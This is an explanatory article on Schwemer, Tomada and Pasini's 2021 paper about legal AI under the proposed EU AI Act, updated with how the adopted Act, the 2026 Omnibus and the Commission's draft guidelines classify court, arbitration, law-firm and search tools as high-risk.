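# Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini on legal AI under the EU AI Act

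## What did the paper examine, and which legal software counts as AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the proposal for it on 21 April 2021. Two months later, *Legal AI Systems in the EU's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini, 2021) examined what the proposal would mean for the software that lawyers and courts use. Sebastian Felix Schwemer and Letizia Tomada were at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Information and Innovation Law, and Tommaso Pasini was in the university's computer science department.

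Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini wrote the paper for LegalAIIA, a workshop on AI and "intelligent assistance" for legal professionals, held on 21 June 2021 alongside ICAIL, an academic conference on AI and law, in São Paulo. The organisers listed it under "ideation papers", separately from research papers and application papers. The label is fair, since the eight pages are a close reading of the draft AI Act, with no experiment or survey of courts. The work was part of Legalese, a Copenhagen project co-financed by Innovation Fund Denmark. The paper uses thephrase "legal AI and IA" throughout, with IA short for intelligent assistance. It never draws a firm line between the two and hardly needs to, because the draft Act treated both alike.

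Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini mainly argue that the Commission defined "AI system" so broadly that most legal software would qualify, but drew the high-risk category for "administration of justice and democratic processes" so narrowly that it would cover very little of that software. The high-risk category matters in practice because the law allows these systems only if they meet detailed requirements. They also find the category's boundaries very unclear.

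For contract review, Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini mention eBrevia, which extracts data from contracts, and LawGeex, which checks whether a contract stays within preset parameters. ROSS Intelligence let lawyers do legal research by asking questions in ordinary language, and other programs drafted documents. Lex Machina searched patent decisions for patterns that might indicate how future cases would go, while Ravel Law predicted outcomes and suggested which language persuades a particular judge. For courts, they cite a Polish system that once a day randomly assigns cases to judges across 364 ordinary courts. Most of their caveats concern prediction tools, which work from statistical patterns instead of legal reasoning, sometimes rely on facts that no court has established, and learn from databases that leave out settled cases or, in small jurisdictions, contain few judgments.

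### A product-safety law with four tiers

The Commission modelled the proposal on EU product-safety law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of its wording to a 2008 Decision that serves as a template for product rules, and noted that its main enforcers, the "market surveillance authorities", also come from product-safety law. Schwemer and colleagues stress that the proposal therefore gave no new rights to the people whom an AI system affects. It placed duties on the provider, who develops an AI system (or has it developed) and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, and on the user, who uses it under their authority in a professional capacity. The Act's term for the user is "deployer". If a court bought a research tool, the vendor would be the provider, the court would be the user, and the litigant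 would have no role under the proposal.

How heavy the duties are depends on four tiers of risk, meaning risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Commission proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities.
- **High risk.** The system is lawful if it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight.
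- **Limited risk.** Only transparency duties apply. An advanced legal chatbot, for instance, might have to disclose that it is not a person.
- **Minimal risk.** The Commission relied on voluntary codes of conduct here, and expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall into this tier.

Schwemer and colleagues set the banned tier aside as irrelevant to legal work, which was reasonable given the proposal's short list. That judgment is a little less safe now, because the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including certain assessments of the risk that an individual will commit a crime. Those assessments are close to the criminal-justice analytics mentioned in the paper's introduction.

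A system can become high-risk by two routes. The first is for regulated products with AI safety components, such as machinery, toys or medical devices. The second, which applies to legal software, is Annex III, a list of eight "areas": biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Each area contains one or more specific "use cases", and a system must match one of them to be high-risk under the annex. In the proposal, the justice area had only one use case, point 8(a), which covered AI that assists judicial authorities with facts and law.

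Under the proposal, the Commission could add a use case to the high-risk list by itself, provided that the use case fell within an existing area and its risk was at least as severe and as probable as the risks of those already listed. Adding an area would require new legislation. A legal tool outside all eight areas would therefore stay out of the high-risk tier until the legislature acted, however risky the tool turned out to be.

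### Three questions for any legal tool

Schwemer and colleagues turn this structure into a flow chart, which amounts to the following test.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the tool an "AI system" under Article 3(1)? | Outside the law's scope | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Does it fall in the justice area (or another area of Annex III)? | Not high-risk; voluntary codes of conduct | Go to question 3 |
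| 3. Does it match the listed use case, here point 8(a)? | Not high-risk for now; voluntary codes of conduct, and the Commission may add its use case later | High-risk: the detailed requirements apply |

A "no" to question 1 therefore frees the tool from all the Act's obligations, including the chatbot disclosure, but after a "no" to question 3 the provider could still be affected by a later Commission decision. The Act has since gained a fourth question, the filter in Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks.

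### Question 1 under the proposal

Under the Commission's definition, software counted as AI if it used at least one technique listed in Annex I and could produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that serve goals set by people and influence its surroundings. Annex I grouped the techniques under three headings: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, including expert systems; and statistical methods, along with Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation. The Commission could update the list to keep pace with technology.

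The condition about outputs excludes little, since nearly every useful program produces something that someone acts on. Only the list of techniques could narrow the definition, and Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini found it "difficult to think of programs that do not fit". Their two examples learn nothing from data. A logic program can consist entirely of rules that a person has written by hand in a formal language, and a search program can run entirely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for searching a large space of possibilities. Both use a listed technique. So do legal expert systems, in which specialists encode legal rules and the program applies them to the facts of a case. Such systems have existed for decades, and the paper cites a 1981 RAND Corporation study for the hand-built kind. The Commission did not exempt intelligent assistance either.

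Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini then looked for grounds to read the definition more narrowly. The term "artificial intelligence" might imply something narrower than software in general. Recital 3 described AI as a fast-evolving family of technologies (a recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that explains its aims but is not a rule). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose definition had inspired the Commission's, referred to "varying levels of autonomy", but the proposal used that phrase only in recital 6. The Commission's impact assessment, if anything, supported a broad reading, since it described AI as having traditionally focused on rule-based algorithms. They concluded that the definition was as broad as it looked and that the real narrowing happened in Annex III.

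This reading is hard to fault on the 2021 text, since even a spreadsheet that computes an average arguably uses a "statistical approach". But the breadth of the definition mattered less than it might seem, because being an AI system brought almost no duties by itself. Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini also observe that the rules on training data would barely affect a program that doesn't learn from data.

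### Question 1 under the Act

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rewrote the definition before they adopted the Act. They removed the list of techniques and the Commission's power to update it, and Annex I now lists product laws instead. The central criterion is inference. An AI system is a machine-based system, designed for some degree of autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so a program that never learns can still qualify.

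The legislators' explanation in *Recital 12* of the Act supports both counting legal expert systems as AI and excluding them. It excludes software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but it also lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, among the techniques that make inference possible. A hand-built legal expert system fits both descriptions because people wrote every rule and the program derives conclusions from them.

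The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) partly resolve this. The Commission approved their content on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. It lists expert systems among the knowledge-based techniques, giving early programs for medical diagnosis as an example, and accepts that an expert system which turns a person's input into a recommendation has enough autonomy. It excludes "basic data processing", meaning fixed human-programmed rules with neither machine learning nor logic-based inference. It also excludes classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions, as well as purely descriptive statistics and predictions that amount to taking an average. However, the guidelines also mention "non-AI medical device expert systems", so calling software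 an expert system does not settle whether it counts as AI.

A purely rule-based legal expert system is therefore probably still covered, provided that it reasons. For example, a program might store the statutory conditions for unfair dismissal as separate rules and use an inference engine to chain them into a conclusion about new facts. That would match the Commission's account of a knowledge-based system. A calculator that adds a three-year limitation period to a date looks like basic data processing, and so does a template that inserts a clause whenever the user ticks a box. But a programmer can often implement the same legal rules either way and get identical answers, and it would be odd if that choice determined whether the program counts as AI. The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European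 Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

Two details in the 2026 amendments favour the inclusive reading, though neither shows where the threshold lies. The Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left Article 3(1) unchanged but added a classification scheme for the bodies that assess AI systems, with a code for "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems". It also restated a rule on test data for high-risk systems developed without training models, which would be pointless if only learning systems counted as AI.

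Most of the products discussed in the paper, such as contract review, research or drafting software built on machine learning, are AI systems under both the proposal and the Act. The new definition matters for simpler tools, because the remark that almost any program would fit was true only of the proposal. A program that draws judges at random under fixed rules, as the Polish one may do, could now fall outside the law. A litigation dashboard that only shows how often a judge granted past motions resembles the sales dashboards that the Commission excludes. The status of heuristic search is uncertain, because the Commission excludes classical heuristics but lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques.

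### From proposal to application

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes the proposal |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the Act, which enters into force on 1 August 2024 |
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the original bans begin to apply |
| 19 May 2026 | The Commission publishes draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and Council sign the Omnibus, which enters into force on 27 July 2026 |
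| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III systems, including those in the justice area |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin to apply to AI in regulated products |

Sources differ on when the legislators adopted the Omnibus. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. That must be a mistake, because the official text records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, and Parliament's own resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), is also dated 16 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, confirms that the Omnibus was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July.

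The Omnibus postponed the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory structures were not ready. The Commission's guidance was also late. It was due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the final version was planned for adoption by the end of the year. In early December 2026 there was no sign of an adopted text. The guidelines would not be binding even if adopted, as the Commission notes in their opening part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

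Courts may not have to comply by 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council provided that the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service before that date only after their design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

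## Whose tools are covered: courts, law firms or arbitrators?

Point 8(a) of the proposal covered only tools that assist a "judicial authority" in researching and interpreting facts and law and in applying the law to the facts. The Commission did not define "judicial authority", so Schwemer and colleagues went through the bodies that might qualify. They concluded that only certain tools for the public legal sector would be high-risk.

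The legislators left "judicial authority" undefined in the Act but widened the provision that contains it. Point 8(a) of the adopted version (European Union, 2024) covers AI intended for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf", or "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Alternative dispute resolution (ADR) means resolving a dispute outside court with the help of an impartial third party, such as an arbitrator, a mediator or a complaints board. The legislators added the references to ADR and to use on an authority's behalf, which settle several of the cases that the paper left open.

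### Courts and prosecutors

Courts clearly qualify as judicial authorities. Schwemer and colleagues considered a narrow reading of the term that covers only bodies able to provide the effective judicial protection promised in Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. This reading would exclude a public prosecutor's office. They supported it with an advocate general's 2019 opinion in a European arrest warrant case. Advocates general advise the Court of Justice but do not bind it, and the Court took a wider view in that case. It accepted Lithuania's prosecutor general as a judicial authority because the office was independent of the executive. In a parallel judgment, it rejected German prosecutors because the executive could influence their decisions.

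The European Commission builds on this case law in the draft guidelines. It describes a judicial authority as an independent body, established by law, that can make binding decisions in the administration of justice. The term can extend beyond judges, but a body counts only while it performs judicial functions. Offices that manage the courts do not count, and neither do data protection or competition authorities acting as administrative bodies. Whether prosecutors' tools are covered depends on how independent the prosecutors are under national law and on what the tools are for. If the arrest-warrant rulings also apply to the AI Act, a tool that applies the law to a case file could be high-risk when sold to prosecutors in Lithuania but not to those in Germany.

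Annex III also has a law-enforcement area that covers prosecutors. AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence, for example, is high-risk there whether or not the prosecutor is independent. Independence matters only for tools that no law-enforcement use case describes, such as one that interprets a statute. The paper named law enforcement as another area of possible interest for legal AI but did not pursue it.

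### Work done on a court's behalf

The words "on their behalf" stop a provider from avoiding the high-risk rules by selling only to a court's contractors. According to the European Commission, a private party acts on behalf of a public authority if the authority has delegated an activity to it or asked for its support in a specific case. A firm that acts voluntarily, or to meet its own legal obligations, is not acting on the authority's behalf.

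Some court-appointed experts therefore come within point 8(a). One example is a psychologist whom a family court asks to report on a child's situation and who uses AI to analyse the case material. The psychologist works within the court's mandate and under its procedural control, which the Commission treats as decisive. An expert hired by one of the parents is not covered, even if the court will read the report.

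A psychologist might use the same software for a court in March and for a parent in April, but the provider has to classify the product before selling it. The provider must therefore decide whether court-appointed experts are among the intended users and describe the product accordingly.

### Complaint boards and arbitration

Schwemer and colleagues found it unclear whether the proposal covered the complaint boards common in Scandinavia. They named Forbrugerklagenævnet, Denmark's consumer complaints board, and Personvernnemnda, which hears appeals against Norway's data protection authority. They also questioned whether "judicial authority" could include arbitration or other alternative or online dispute resolution. The proposal's wording justified the doubt, since these bodies may decide disputes but are not ordinary courts.

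The Act now covers alternative dispute resolution (ADR). Under Recital 61, tools used in ADR should be treated as high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings produces "legal effects for the parties", a condition that appears only in the preamble. The same test should apply to online dispute resolution, since point 8(a) does not distinguish between online and in-person proceedings. The European Commission counts complaints boards, ombudsmen, mediation and arbitration as ADR, and its list of possible ADR bodies also includes equality bodies and professional disciplinary bodies.

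Suppose a consumer asks a complaints board to order a refund, and national law makes the board's decision binding on the trader but leaves the consumer free to go to court. The board uses software that reads the file, identifies the relevant law and drafts a decision. The board is an ADR body and the software does the kind of work that point 8(a) describes, so the only doubt is whether a decision that binds one side is enough. The European Commission says it is, which makes the software high-risk on its reading. It rejects the argument, which the software's provider might make, that "the parties" means both of them. The Commission's reading seems right, because a mistake in a binding decision can cost the trader as much as a mistake in a judgment. If the board could only recommend a refund, the same software would fall outside point 8(a), even if traders nearly always complied.

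National law determines whether a board's decision is binding, so the same product could be high-risk for a board in one country but not for a board in another. A provider who sells to both would have to treat it as high-risk, because one listed use in the intended purpose is enough. Separately, under a 2025 amendment to the EU's directive on consumer ADR, the parties must be told if the board uses automated means in its decision-making, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. This applies whether or not the technology counts as AI.

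Mediation usually produces a voluntary agreement, and the Commission places tools for such procedures outside point 8(a). But under EU law the parties can have that agreement made enforceable like a judgment, and the draft guidelines do not settle whether a mediator's tool then becomes high-risk. The Norwegian board also remains a hard case. An appeal against a public authority is not an obvious example of ADR, and the Commission does not count "quasi-adjudicative" bodies as judicial authorities. The board might still qualify as a tribunal under the Court of Justice's criteria, which include permanence, compulsory jurisdiction and independence.

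Arbitration is clearer, because arbitral awards generally bind the parties and courts can enforce them. The dispute is over who counts as the "ADR body". The Commission's list includes commercial arbitration institutions, and on 23 July 2026 the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) and fifteen other institutions objected in a joint letter. *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026), by the arbitration law firm Aceris Law, sets out their argument that the draft guidelines risk placing the duties on the wrong actor, because the institutions administer cases while a tribunal of one or more arbitrators decides them. The institutions want the Commission to exclude them, as it does the offices that manage the courts.

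The objection is persuasive for purely administrative work. It would not exempt arbitrators' tools from the Act, and the institutions do not ask for that. *We have signed a letter to the EU Commission about AI*, a statement by Ciarb, one of the signatories, accepts that the duties should apply to AI that tribunals use for decision-making. Aceris Law points out that some arbitrations involve no institution, which makes it unclear whether an arbitrator who uses AI independently is covered. The text of the Act suggests that the arbitrator's tool is covered, because point 8(a) refers simply to use in alternative dispute resolution and the word "bodies" appears only in recital 61.

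Institutions also take some decisions themselves, such as whether to uphold a party's challenge to an arbitrator. AI that researches and drafts such a decision is hard to describe as administrative. Aceris Law mentions an American Arbitration Association system that analyses the parties' claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews and issues. The firm suggests that the human's role may affect the classification. Under the draft guidelines, that role would not take the system out of point 8(a), because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. It could matter only under the filter, and a system that drafts the award is unlikely to qualify for that.

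In *Clashing Frameworks*, Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira (2025) want the Commission to remove commercial arbitration from the high-risk list, wholly or in part. They argue that experienced companies with good lawyers can agree on their own procedure, unlike consumers or employees. That is a reasonable case for changing the law, but the Act does not currently distinguish between these groups.

### Law firms and academic research

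Schwemer and colleagues had little doubt that contract review software, due diligence software and tools for academic legal research fall outside the high-risk category. A law firm is not a judicial authority, and the title of the area, "administration of justice and democratic processes", also points to public functions. The European Commission agrees about lawyers, because parties and their representatives do not act on behalf of a court, even when they use AI to help submit documents to one. The draft's section on point 8(a) does not discuss academics, but a researcher who studies case law independently is not acting for a court either.

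The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to protect people from errors in binding decisions, since an opponent can contest a lawyer's argument and a judge can reject it. It does little for a client who loses because the lawyer's software overlooked a precedent. The paper notes in a footnote that another area of Annex III may still apply. A law firm that uses AI to select job applicants, for example, has to check whether the employment area applies.

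### A search tool that lawyers and a judge share

The paper's hardest example is a legal search tool such as ROSS Intelligence, which law firms use and on which a judge also relies. Schwemer and colleagues start from the definition of "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. They conclude that the provider sets this purpose unilaterally. If the provider markets the tool to courts, it is a tool for judicial authorities. If the provider markets it only to private practice and a judge uses it anyway, it probably is not. (Whether case search is a covered task at all is a separate question.)

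They then add that the lawmaker chose to treat the same system differently "dependent on its concrete use". This does not fit their own analysis. The judge may search for precedents in the same way in both cases, with only the provider's description differing, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The remark holds only if "concrete use" means the use the provider has specified. The European Commission says that the circumstances in which a judicial authority uses a system are not decisive, which supports their main argument but not this remark.

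If the provider's description of a tool determines its risk class, a provider could avoid the high-risk requirements by writing "for law firms only" in its brochure, even if judges also subscribe. The paper also leaves out products for "legal professionals" in general, which may be the most common case.

The general principles in the draft guidelines limit this freedom. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. A tool for "legal professionals" that can analyse a case and suggest an outcome would therefore probably count as intended for courts too. A provider that sells only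 to law firms can keep its product out of point 8(a), but all its materials must be consistent with that restriction. The provider makes this assessment, and market surveillance authorities can check it.

The Court of Justice might not go as far as the Commission. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and has a separate concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside that purpose. The Commission's approach treats some uses that the provider never mentioned as intended. But if a provider advertises a product for every kind of work, it is fair for a regulator to take the advertisement literally.

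The draft guidelines also give an example similar to the paper's, a national case-law database that both the public and court staff search. The European Commission accepts that this system is intended to assist judicial authorities among others, and exempts it only because its tasks are narrow. A tool can therefore fall under point 8(a) even if judicial authorities are not its only intended users.

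### A judge who uses a general chatbot

Suppose a judge pastes the parties' submissions into a general-purpose chatbot and asks who should win. If the provider has advertised the chatbot for all kinds of work and has not consistently excluded judicial use, the draft guidelines would already treat it as high-risk. The provider would then have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and the judge or the court would be the deployer. This would be a drastic result, because very few of the provider's customers use the chatbot to decide cases. Providers therefore have a strong reason to exclude judicial use clearly.

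If the provider has excluded them, the judge may take over the provider's role. Under Article 25(1)(c) of the Act, a deployer becomes the provider by modifying the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The corresponding rule in the proposal applied only to systems that were already high-risk, so it would not have covered this judge. Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira discuss a similar case, in which an arbitrator uses ChatGPT. They consider any core decision-making task clearly high-risk under Article 25(1)(c) and conclude that the arbitrator may take on some of a provider's duties, such as ensuring data quality and keeping compliance documentation, though they acknowledge that the provision's scope is unclear.

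Their reading suits general chatbots, which need no technical change to serve a new purpose and so would rarely fall under a rule that required one. But the Act speaks of modifying the intended purpose, which the provider's documents define, and typing a question does not change those documents. If every unintended use were a modification, the concept of misuse would also cover very little. A more convincing reading is that a court that adopts the chatbot for drafting judgments and issues instructions for that work has plausibly given it a new purpose, while a judge who consults it once probably has not. This distinction leaves a gap in protection, because the litigant faces much the same risk in both cases.

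A judge would also struggle to carry out a provider's duties for a model that a company has trained. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate and share information, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The duties might then pass to the court without the judge having a right to the documentation. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, the cautious course is for courts to use a general chatbot only for tasks that don't involve the merits of a case, such as polishing the language of a judgment that the judge has already written.

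## Which tasks make a court's AI tool high-risk?

An AI tool intended for a court is high-risk only if it also helps with certain tasks. Point 8(a) describes these as "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and "applying the law to a ...". The legislators kept this wording from the proposal, so the questions that Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini raised about it in 2021, most of which depend on how the word "and" is read, also arise under the Act.

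### The literal reading

Schwemer and colleagues argue that, under a literal reading of the Act, the tasks are cumulative. To be high-risk, a system would have to help the judge research and interpret both the facts and the law, and also apply the law to the facts. A system that did only some of this would not be high-risk, even if a court relied on it every day.

Case-law search would then fall outside point 8(a), because a search engine neither finds facts nor applies the law to them. Schwemer and colleagues accept that it can still mislead a judge, citing a 2016 paper by Susan Nevelow Mart for the risk that a search algorithm's design biases which cases appear relevant. Prediction tools such as Ravel Law come closer to meeting the literal test, but they would have to help research facts as well as interpret them, and it is unclear what that would involve. This leaves only "jack-of-all-trades"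 systems, which Schwemer and colleagues suspect did not exist in 2021.

That result is odd, because the Commission had justified the use case in its impact assessment partly by the growing opportunities for courts to use such systems. The literal reading also depends on a judge's work dividing neatly into deciding and preparing to decide. Schwemer and colleagues doubt that it does, with good reason, since a judge often works out what a rule means while deciding which facts matter.

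The word "and" does not require the cumulative reading either. If a job advertisement says that a clerk assists judges in drafting and proofreading judgments, a clerk who only proofreads a particular judgment is still doing the job. The cumulative reading would also exempt a program that proposes a judgment based on the facts the judge has found, because it does no factual research, even though few tools are more directly involved in the decision.

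### The purposive reading

Schwemer and colleagues then interpret the provision in light of its purpose. Recital 40 of the proposal justified the high-risk category by the possible impact on democracy, the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial, and mentioned "potential biases, errors and opacity". The legislators kept these aims in recital 61 of the Act. Schwemer and colleagues therefore suggest that even a tool that only searches case law could be high-risk, to the extent that its results may affect a fair trial. For example, a judge may miss the decisive precedent because a search engine puts it on the fifth page of results, and the losing party may never find out why.

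The paper also contains a good argument against this reading. The Commission can add use cases to Annex III, so there is less reason to stretch the existing ones to cover new risks. The aim also sets no clear limit, since errors and bias in a transcript or translation can affect a fair trial too. The aim can help to choose between two plausible meanings of point 8(a), but it can't replace the list of tasks.

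### Either task is enough

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission rejects the cumulative reading. The Commission considers a tool high-risk if the tool helps a court either research and interpret the facts and the law or apply the law to the facts, because both tasks matter greatly to individual decisions. The program that proposes a judgment from the judge's own findings is therefore high-risk.

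The draft is inconsistent on this point. Paragraph 407, which introduces the conditions, still joins the two tasks with "and", as the Act does. For alternative dispute resolution, the Commission uses "and" in paragraph 425 and "or" in paragraph 434. The Commission gives reasons only for the alternative reading, so the remaining uses of "and" are probably oversights. But a provider could defend the cumulative reading before the Court of Justice by citing the Act's text, which the guidelines cannot change.

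The Commission's examples imply that a tool can count as helping with research and interpretation even if it deals only with law or only with facts, though the Commission does not say so directly. A case-law database is within point 8(a) because it helps with the law, and the Commission lists a program that checks a draft judgment for overlooked facts among the systems that are within point 8(a) but exempt.

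Schwemer and colleagues also asked how much of a judge's work a system must take over before it "assists" the judge, which they saw as a question about the degree of automation. The Commission looks instead at how directly the system's output bears on judicial reasoning. A system can be high-risk even if it doesn't recommend a decision and only helps to assess one element of a case. Transcribing a hearing is not directly enough linked to judicial reasoning, even though a mistake in the transcript could harm a party.

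| Tool used by a court | Classification in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or their reasoning | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type of case | Within point 8(a), but exempt |
| Proofreads a judgment that a judge has written | Exempt, if within point 8(a) at all |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside point 8(a) |
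| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Outside point 8(a) |

The European Commission counts systems that draft court decisions as high-risk even if the claim is small. It also counts systems that draft orders for payment of undisputed debts as high-risk.

The chronology is the least convincing example. The Commission reasons that the system organises factual material without evaluating it. But if two witnesses date the same phone call differently and the system picks one date, it has in effect resolved a factual dispute, and the judge may not notice. A provider who wants to stay outside point 8(a) should make the system show both dates with their sources.

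### Outcome prediction

None of the examples in the European Commission's draft is a tool that predicts how a case will end, though the Commission notes that the examples are not exhaustive. The closest, which the Commission considers high-risk, is a system for repetitive cases that extracts the facts of a claim, finds similar past cases and suggests text for the decision based on their outcomes.

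A tool that predicts case outcomes should count as high-risk when its provider intends it for judges' use in pending cases. On the Commission's reading, the tool only has to assist the judge in applying the law, so it would probably not help the provider to object that a statistical forecast doesn't apply the law at all. If a judge learns that a claim like the one in front of them has an 80% chance of success, the forecast bears directly on how they will decide it. The concerns about bias and opacity in recital 61 are particularly strong here, since the judge may be unable to see why the program reached its figure.

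By contrast, a general statistic, such as last year's number of successful tenancy claims, does not assess any particular claim and may not even be the output of an AI system.

### The filter

The filter, which the legislators added to the Act, is for listed systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system can qualify if its provider intends it to do at least one of the following:

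- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting claims into contract and inheritance cases;
- improve the result of a completed human activity, such as the style of a finished judgment;
- detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task, such as extracting facts from a claim and grouping it with similar claims.

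The European Commission wants these conditions interpreted narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A claim-sorting system loses the exemption if it also recommends, on more than technical grounds, whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff review the recommendation. A system that evaluates the specific case also goes beyond preparatory work.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a recruitment system that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters in the process. A court system that looks for unusual judgments by evaluating individual judges would presumably be high-risk for the same reason, even though it profiles the judges and not the litigants.

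The provider decides whether the filter applies. Before marketing the system, a provider that relies on the filter must document its assessment, including which condition the system meets and why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. The other duties for high-risk systems then do not apply to the provider or the deployer. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and penalise a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules.

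Because of the filter, it matters whether a tool falls outside point 8(a) or falls within it but is exempt. The provider of a tool outside point 8(a) has nothing to document or register under these rules. A court considering buying an exempt tool can look it up in the database, as the Commission encourages deployers to do.

In the Omnibus, the Commission proposed to abolish this registration duty. The European Parliament and Council kept it because they considered it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they deleted the short summary of the provider's grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available from the registration form. The provider must still name the condition it relies on. A litigant can therefore learn from the database that a provider considers its system "preparatory", but not why. An authority can obtain the full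 reasoning by requesting the assessment.

### One search tool in three versions

A case-law search tool marketed to courts falls within the justice area because of its intended purpose. Its classification then depends on whether it is an AI system, what it does for the judge and whether the filter applies.

In the first version, the judge searches by keyword or area of law. If the tool only matches words under fixed rules, it may not be an AI system. If it is one, the draft guidelines classify it in two different ways. Under paragraph 421, merely retrieving information is not "researching", so even advanced search tools generally fall outside point 8(a). But under the heading "Advanced search engines", the Commission places a national database shared by the public and court staff within point 8(a), then exempts it because its task is narrow and procedural. That database also processes ordinary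 language and writes summaries, which might explain the difference, though the Commission does not say so.

The reason for exempting search tools, that they perform a narrow procedural task, is also weak. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that a system that scores or ranks input data does not perform such a task, and nearly every modern search engine ranks its results. The condition for preparatory tasks fits search better, since the legislators gave searching as an example in recital 53.

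The keyword tool is not high-risk on either view, but the provider has to document and register it under only one of them. Until the Commission settles the matter, a cautious provider should do both. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by a compliance software company, argues that authorities will start from the Commission's reading. It also argues that a provider who departs from that reading will need a reasoned file, though the exemption already requires one.

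The second version also writes summaries. In its database example, the Commission exempts summaries of published decisions and of search results. Yet in paragraph 422 it includes "identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text" among the functions likely to make a system high-risk. The two passages are consistent if the test is whether the summary is tailored to a pending case. A standard summary of a judgment, the same for every reader, would then be exempt, while an explanation of what ten judgments mean for this tenant's claim would be high-risk. Even on this view the exemption is generous, because a standard summary that omits an exception to a rule can mislead a judge just as badly.

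In the third version, the judge uploads the claim and the defence, and the tool analyses the facts, selects precedents and suggests how they apply. This version is high-risk, and the filter doesn't exempt it because the tool influences the decision too much. It would probably still be high-risk if it didn't suggest how the precedents apply, since paragraph 422 gives "suggesting relevant precedents" on the facts of a case as an example of assistance that goes beyond retrieval.

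The difficult cases lie between the first version and the third. Suppose the judge types "landlord ended lease after tenant withheld rent because of mould", and the software finds judgments with a similar meaning. This is a natural-language search, which the Commission exempts, but it also matches precedents to the facts of a case, which the Commission treats as high-risk. The same software might do both without any technical change. Its classification could then depend on whether the provider's instructions tell judges to enter a legal topic or to paste in the parties' submissions.

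The Commission has therefore adopted part of the paper's conclusion, which was based on the Act's purpose. A search tool can be high-risk when it analyses the case, but the risk of biased search results is not enough by itself to make it high-risk.

### Several tools that together do a judge's work

Schwemer and colleagues asked whether it matters if a court uses one system with all the listed capabilities or several that have them only in combination. It would matter a great deal on the cumulative reading, because a company could sell legal research, factual analysis and drafting as three products, and none of them would be high-risk. The Commission's alternative reading mostly closes this loophole, because the drafting product is high-risk by itself.

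The European Commission also treats several AI systems as one if they form part of a larger system and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. It applies this to the system for repetitive cases, where a module that only extracts and groups facts could be exempt as preparatory but loses the exemption when it works with modules that find similar decisions and suggest text. The same principle covers AI agents that pass work to one another. A procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the case.

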